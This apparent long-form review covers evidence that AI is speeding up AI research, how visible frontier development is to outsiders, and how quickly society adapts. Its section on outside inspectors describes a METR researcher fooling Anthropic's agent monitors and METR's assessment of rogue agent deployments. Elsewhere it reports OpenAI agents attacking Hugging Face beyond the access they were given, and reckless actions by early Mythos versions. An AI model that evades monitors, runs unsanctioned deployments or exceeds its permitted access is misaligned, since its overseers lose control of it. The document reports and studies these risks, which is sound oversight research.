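The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Mythos had looked like a sudden jump. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The 95 percent interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Any such index also depends on an assumption about how much harder one task is than another. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, the newest models have improved more than its main estimate suggests. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

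METR gives two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case some of the later improvement isn't real and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined trend less reliable. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a more ordinary year would look fast by comparison. Because one company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, 1.4 is probably the better starting point for a claim about AI in general.

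METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

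AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI can therefore double the pace of progress while people still run the research. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

Readers can't check much of the case for that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He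 agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

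Despite the redactions, outsiders can test the trend in the index, because METR published a graph of it. They can't test the 80 percent figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and outsiders can't test that finding either.

### Released and unreleased models

Anthropic's public models alone give weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that they could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern because they continue along a steeper line. Including the latest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

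METR dates each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. The public gets models later, but a constant delay wouldn't make progress look slower. If every model came out three months after employees got it, the public trend would have the same slope but run three months behind.

The delay does leave less evidence of a recent change. In October 2026, a public series three months behind would show nine months of the new trend instead of twelve. With so few models, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. A growing delay would also make public progress look slower than it was. Suppose a company released models immediately in October 2025 but with a three-month delay by October 2026. The public would see nine months of progress over those twelve months, so a doubled pace would look like 1.5 times the old one.

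dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. This would make the lasting acceleration real but smaller than METR's estimate. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be other versions of the same models. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, these two models add little independent evidence.

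Todd thought the jump at Mythos might come from the model's unusual size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that places the model in a new tier above Opus. It suggests that progress may slow again, though perhaps not to the old rate. But METR is confident that the computing power used in training didn't drive the acceleration. That and the later unreleased models are evidence against size as a full explanation.

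Public models are also improving at the skills that AI research needs. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found rapid gains in these skills, but also found that they are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's index has the same problem, because models get nearly full marks on more and more of its benchmarks.

### From double the pace to ten times the labour

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated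 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more:

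1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Since computing power isn't growing any faster than before, all the extra speed must come from software, which must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
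3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, sustaining the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The range in step 1 depends on how much of ordinary progress comes from software. If software and computing power each supply half, and computing power's contribution stays fixed, software's contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for total progress to double. If software normally supplies two thirds, its contribution has to rise by a factor of 2.5.

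Step 2 uses a standard economic formula, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to *L*^*a* *K*^(1−*a*). Here *L* is labour, *K* is computing power for experiments and *a* is the weight of labour. Cotra sets *a* to one half, and the answer depends heavily on that choice:

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
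|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 4 times | 5.2 times |
| One half | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| One third | 8 times | 15.6 times | 27 times |

Ten times the labour is a bigger increase than ten times as many staff, because people in large teams slow each other down. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

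Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls. The match adds little support, because METR gave the polls hardly any weight and a different value of *a* would have produced a very different number. Tenfold faster labour is a reasonable but unmeasured middle estimate.

The calculation matters for the earlier dispute over whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. In the most pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's results, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If AI help caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, that version is probably wrong.

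But giving computing power a weight of one half also makes a runaway feedback loop harder to sustain. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns to research, *r*, would have to be above 2, whereas Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If ten times the labour makes software progress only two or three times as fast, another tenfold increase won't make it a hundred times as fast. The loop could still accelerate, because Anthropic keeps adding chips and AI may get better at choosing experiments. Cotra's headline conclusion, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on these gains continuing.

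### A steeper trend or an accelerating one

After a year at twice its old speed, Anthropic would be one year ahead of its old trend. It could get there through many small improvements, without a jump. This is close to what Christiano described in 2018, with AI gradually speeding up research.

Christiano now takes seriously the possibility that this process ends quickly. In an interview, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) there was a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

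In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that progress would stay on its old curve once computers did the research. This also gets some support, since progress at Anthropic seems to have left that curve when computers were doing only part of the work. But he expected self-improvement to either die out or keep accelerating, and one year at about twice the old pace doesn't show which will happen, or whether progress will simply continue at a higher speed.

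The available data can't yet distinguish a pace that has doubled and levelled off from one that is still rising. Suppose Anthropic is now working at twice its old speed and, over the next year, either stays there or accelerates smoothly to four times its old speed. After three months, accelerating would have put it ahead by only about 17 days of progress at the old speed. That is roughly 0.7 points on Anthropic's index, less than the difference dprkay noticed between two versions of one model. After a year, the gap would be nearly eleven months of progress at the old speed, which would be much easier to see.

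Even if progress held steady at double its earlier pace, AI's contribution would still have to be growing, because if ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of AI help gives only a temporary boost. This is why Cotra's estimate rises in step 3. Growing AI help can therefore produce a long period of steady, faster progress without an explosion.

### The forecast of November 10

Five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the *AI 2027* group's forecasts sharply forward. It interprets METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). It estimates that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

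The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They roughly define such a researcher as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

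Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of research tasks at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
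| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several use METR's estimate or the staff reports that METR considered very loose evidence, so an error in either would affect more than one row. Extending the automation graph is also unreliable, because the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest, and they can delay everything else.

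The earliest date comes from the full model, which had just produced a seriously wrong forecast. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. This is a normal way to update a model, but those futures were unusually fast, so they also tend to have fast takeoffs. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the group kept the wrong futures. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May pushed the dates back, because the speed-up then seemed to be growing more slowly than in a typical run that reached 1.7.

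Their surprise is still informative because they had been among those expecting the fastest progress, and METR's estimate was well above what their model predicted. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because AI companies had already been saying much the same thing, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

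### What the sceptics dispute

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks in its own index. It also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used a Claude Opus model to put Mythos Preview's score on a scale where it can be compared with public models' scores. On scales like this, the jump to Mythos looks less sudden.

If Anthropic had always tuned its models to the same extent, all its scores would be too high, but the trend would be about right. Tuning could create a false acceleration only if it had increased since October 2025. Nobody has shown that it did, and METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals counts against this. Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to treating the Mythos jump as an industry-wide break than to METR's later estimate, which includes more models.

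Other sceptics doubt that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to real work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and has long argued that their limited ability to learn on the job makes them less productive. But Patel thinks AI research is an exception because it has many measurable goals. If AI becomes very good at AI research, it could produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems could then learn other jobs.

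Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody has to define those goals first. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague idea into something a model can improve at without cheating, which takes data as well as algorithms. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods that improve one measure often improve others. For example, an architecture invented for translation also proved good at generating text and images.

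Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text, work that AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. So the importance of data doesn't by itself mean that people must stay involved, at least at this stage of training.

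Wu's objection remains strong where no good measure exists. Patel's answer works best if the existing measures are enough to reach AGI, and nobody knows whether they are.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI will soon set off an explosion through better software alone, and his objection would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of this happening within three years, on a fixed stock of chips and with little new data from outside. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil thinks such an explosion requires the feedback to continue through many tenfold improvements before it fades, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in that.

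METR's result is much less than ten years of progress in six months, which would be twenty times the normal pace. Anthropic is at about twice the normal pace. AI that takes over more of the research could speed it up for a while even if returns are too low to sustain an explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo should therefore both expect some acceleration at this stage, so seeing it does little to settle which of them is right.

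Raising the chance of an explosion from 20 percent to 50 would take evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. A doubled pace probably isn't that strong, since it would also occur in many futures without an explosion. Reaching four or eight times the old pace, without a matching increase in chips, would be much better evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

Patel found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed more than expected. Both thought that even a 20 percent chance was enough to require serious planning. They differed sharply on the pace of full automation. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil predicts that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and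 control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

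## How much of AI development the public can see

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about events inside AI companies, which few outsiders can observe. In the familiar story of the Singularity, the public doesn't know that the decisive project exists. But the public could know about the project even if the change is sudden. Today the public can see a lot of AI development, but much less of the part where an intelligence explosion would start.

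### Too large for a basement

Data centers are the easiest part of AI development to see. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power each site can supply to its computers. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

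A hidden project would also have to keep growing to keep up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A secret site that matched the record then and never expanded would have only about a sixteenth of the record by December 2026.

Epoch's researchers find data centers through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images. If they know how many chips a site has, they calculate its power from that. Otherwise they often work from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or beside the building. About 80 percent of the time, their estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so they are also hard to hide from banks and investors.

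This method misses much of the capacity at smaller sites. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch's dataset covered only about 26 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. The rest was equivalent to about 15 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Colossus 1 set the size record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, so the untracked chips could fill 150 sites that large. Epoch thinks it has found most of the very largest sites, so a project as big as today's leaders would be hard to hide. A project as big as the leaders of 2024 could still be spread across untracked sites.

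Even a very large project can be kept secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and built whole towns, yet most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. But it had the backing of a wartime government, needed no customers or investors, and operated before commercial satellites. A government could try to develop AI with the same secrecy, but it would be harder.

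All of this evidence depends on powerful AI needing enormous computing power. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could train a human-level AI, satellite images can't reveal the project he worries about. But someone working in a basement can no longer realistically build the world's best language model.

A satellite image also can't show what the chips are doing. One site can run many jobs at once or serve several companies. An outsider who knows a site's power to within 40 percent still can't tell whether its chips are running AI systems that answer customers' questions or ones that do research.

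### What anyone can use or download

More than a billion people use AI, so the public has a good idea of what released models can do. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and describes reckless actions by early versions of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to publish these findings, so system cards aren't just advertising.

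Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so researchers can examine their internal workings, retrain them or remove their safeguards. Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in hacking ability was six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*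 (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months.

So far, abilities that one company had first have appeared in models anyone can download within a year or so. This makes it unlikely that a company could keep an ability secret permanently. But these studies compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test, which may not include a company's best model.

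### What companies keep back

Anthropic noticed early in the training of Mythos Preview that the model was likely to be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before giving staff wide access. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could then use it, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic says this was its first system card for a model it did not make generally available.

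In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. In October, Google limited a leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index while access was still restricted. In both cases, the public could read about the strongest model's abilities but couldn't try it.

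The available dates give only a minimum delay for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on the unreleased model in late July. OpenAI released it on September 3. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users followed within days, according to The Next Web (2026). The standard version refuses the more advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

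| Model | Earliest date inside the company | First outside access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 14, 2023, to the public | More than six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide staff use from February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Existed by late July 2026 | September 3, 2026, in stages | At least five weeks |

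The rows measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that delays are getting longer. GPT-4's delay was longer than that of either 2026 model, and OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2. But companies can now do more with a model before they release it. Anthropic's researchers use unreleased models to build the next ones, while GPT-2 was not capable enough to help anyone build GPT-3.

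Six weeks is also a short lead at the recent pace. If the time horizon doubles every 105 days, it grows by about a third in that time. A member of the public who assumed that companies had systems moderately better than their products would have been right.

Developers are more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published GPT-2's size and design, but the commonly quoted figure for GPT-4's size is an unofficial estimate. The 245-page Mythos Preview card describes the model's training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and AI-generated material. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train each one, and labels its information on the open model "Confident" and its information on GPT-5 "Speculative".

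Press reports in September revealed that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", according to Fast Company Middle East. It lets a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in written text that people can check. Secrecy about methods matters to the dispute over a sudden break because Byrnes expects the decisive step to be a new method. If a company found one, outsiders might see better test scores without knowing that anything fundamental had changed.

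### Inspectors by invitation

A few outsiders have seen more than the public. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. They could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at avoiding detection.

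METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

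To test Anthropic's defences, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and uncovered several new weaknesses, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But an AI doing the same would probably have to think through its plan in writing, and METR found that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

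Even the companies may not know everything their models are doing. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face about two weeks after the first warning sign. This fits METR's finding fairly well, since the agents got out but didn't stay hidden once people investigated.

The Frontier Risk Report is good evidence that outside inspection can work, even at four competing companies at once. METR also thinks that checking a whole company periodically is more promising than checking each model at its public release, which would miss anything that happens earlier. But METR can inspect only what a company agrees to show and publish only what the company agrees to release, which is why its later assessment of Anthropic has redactions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers regularly share evidence about incidents involving their models,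 their ability to stop an agent from doing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research, but METR cannot require them to do so.

### What the law requires

California has gone further than most governments in covering AI that a company uses internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. An analysis for the California State Assembly defines catastrophic risks as those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They do this every three months or, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, on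 another reasonable schedule they choose.

The public doesn't see these summaries, because they are confidential. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the law asks companies to give the regulator summaries rather than the underlying test results, and gives the state no independent way to check them. A company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define that word. It must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to someone else.

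The European Union's rules depend even more on release. They apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report before placing a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, so regulators learn something about internal use when the model is about to go on sale.

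| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When a detailed report on a model is due | Release to anyone outside the company | Placement on the EU market |
| What officials receive about a purely internal model | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure |

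Kwon and Casper think EU law may reach further than this. A company that builds an internal model into a working system in the EU may have "put it into service" for its own use, which could count as placing it on the market. Nobody has tested that reading. It would also apply only to use within the EU, while the leading American companies do most of their research in the United States.

Both sets of rules let a company decide which changes to a model are important enough to report. This is a particular problem for internal models, because engineers can retrain them or give them new tools every day without a launch that would prompt a new assessment. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

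Voluntary reports can also lag behind the models a company uses internally. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and the most capable one it discussed was Opus 4.6. Staff started using Mythos Preview that month. The company updated its analysis in April, when it announced the model.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois, like California, have passed transparency laws for the most powerful models. New York requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. California has also adopted standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

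Charnock and colleagues list facts that companies could report to make such laws more useful: how much of their internal computing goes to unreleased models, how long those models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These figures would help a lot with the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because they would show whether AI was taking over AI research.

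Companies have some good reasons to keep such figures private. A rival that learned of a large shift of computing power towards internal research might feel pressure to do the same, and details of safeguards could help someone get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted auditors. That would help governments more than the public, who would still have to trust the regulators' and auditors' reading of the evidence.

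### A known project with secret contents

A secret project is one the public doesn't know exists, as the Manhattan Project was until August 1945. A known project with secret contents has a name, an address and a stated goal, but outsiders don't know how far along it is or how it works. The company Safe Superintelligence is an extreme example, with a public goal and no product.

AI development in late 2026 resembles a project whose existence is known but whose contents are secret. Anyone can find out which companies are trying to build superintelligence and where their largest data centres are. Most people can use a model that is probably no more than a few months behind its developer's best. They can't find out how the developer trained it, what its successor can already do or how much of the developer's research is now done by AI. A fully secret project could also exist, but nothing suggests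 that one leads the field.

This counts heavily against the idea that an unknown developer could win the race to superintelligence, but much less against the underlying worry that the public might learn about a superintelligence too late to do anything. *AI 2027* describes this happening even though everybody has heard of OpenBrain, the company that builds it.

If AI improves faster, companies can also hide more progress without becoming more secretive. Six weeks passed between staff use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would hide about 14 months of progress at the earlier pace, and one of California's quarterly summaries would have to cover two and a half years of it.

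However, the largest possible acceleration would be hard to hide. To run the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate, OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT, which the public would notice. If it ran 10 million instead, customers might see only higher prices and slower answers, which could have many other causes.

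## Whether society changes as abruptly as the technology

The early writers predicted a break in human history as well as in what machines can do, but one could happen without the other. If an AI company made ten years of progress in twelve months and outsiders noticed only slower answers, few people would remember that year as the end of an era. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), therefore separates the claim that superintelligence is coming soon from the claim that it will transform the world soon after it arrives. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, so the second claim needs its own argument.

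### Capability and power

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will have sudden effects on the world. A technology changes an economy only through diffusion, its spread through firms, institutions and daily life. People have to develop products, train staff, reorganise work and change laws, which takes time however fast the technology improves. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 percent a year. It was remarkable because it continued for decades.

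Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. An AI might know more medicine than any researcher, but it can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. They criticise Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mixing the two in his description of "powerful AI", which includes both proving unsolved theorems, a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which people would have to allow.

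This makes AGI hard to recognise. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody can test that in a laboratory, because an AI's performance in a job depends on how an employer organises the work around it. The work also changes, since people move to other tasks when AI makes some tasks cheap. Benchmarks are easier to test, but a developer can build a system that does well on them and is of little use for anything else.

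Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common comparison between the race to AGI and the Manhattan Project. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy", because the explosion clearly showed that the bomb worked and the bomb helped to end a war quickly. They expect AGI to have no recognisable moment of arrival and no immediate effect. If they are right, a lead of a few months would matter little, and a country would gain more from using AI well over the following decades than from building AGI first.

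### Ways around slow diffusion

AI might do much of the adapting itself. Developing products, training staff and reorganising work are mostly intellectual jobs, which an AGI could by definition do. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes further and imagines robots that mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. People would have to make the first million robots in the ordinary way. If the number of robots then doubled every year, there would be about a billion after ten years, without any existing firm having to reorganise.

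That would be much faster than the spread of electricity, but it would not happen overnight. Permits, legal disputes and winning people's trust would still take time, however quickly AI did the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor are also "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will take over human jobs without careful testing and integration by each employer.

A more serious problem for their argument is that AI could gain power without broad adoption. Nuclear weapons changed world politics although few countries ever owned them and ordinary workplaces never had to adopt them. Likewise, an AI company could be the main user of its own AI. The 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, estimated that one company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. If these AI researchers invented a weapon or a way to break into most computers, it would work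 against people who had never used AI. Slow diffusion can protect a society from changes that need its cooperation, but it wouldn't prevent such an attack.

People also don't fully control how much power an AI has. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had chosen to give them internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to discourage careless use of AI. OpenAI did tighten its controls, but only after the attack had done damage.

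They also make an exception for recursive self-improvement. If it proves possible, they write, it could bring "some discontinuities in impact" even while widespread diffusion remains slow, and they want early warning systems for it. Their claim that AGI is not a milestone is therefore compatible with considerable worry about automated AI research.

### Hiring since ChatGPT

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that firms will start using AI well before it changes what they produce. French firms in early 2026 fit this pattern. Genre and Parpais (2026), at the Banque de France, report on a survey of some 7,000 firms. Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67 percent were using generative AI, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. Only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. Firms mostly used AI in support functions, and 38 percent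 said the main obstacle to using it more was a lack of uses for it. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now less to adopt AI than to get lasting improvements from it.

Effects on jobs are easier to see, at least for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the American company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

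| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | Up about 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4% |
| Ages 22–25, three less exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Ages 22–25, two more exposed fifths | Down about 11% |

For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their numbers had kept pace with the others, so the shortfall is 19 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired less rather than dismissing people, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

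The gap reached 15 percent in July 2025, having grown by nearly half a percentage point a month over its first 32 months. Over the next 11 months it grew by slightly more than a third of a point a month, while the longest time horizon that METR had measured rose from less than four hours to about 16. The effect on young workers continued to grow at much the same pace even as AI's abilities improved quickly, as one would expect if the pace depended on employers rather than on the technology.

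AI may not have caused the whole gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Part of the gap opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

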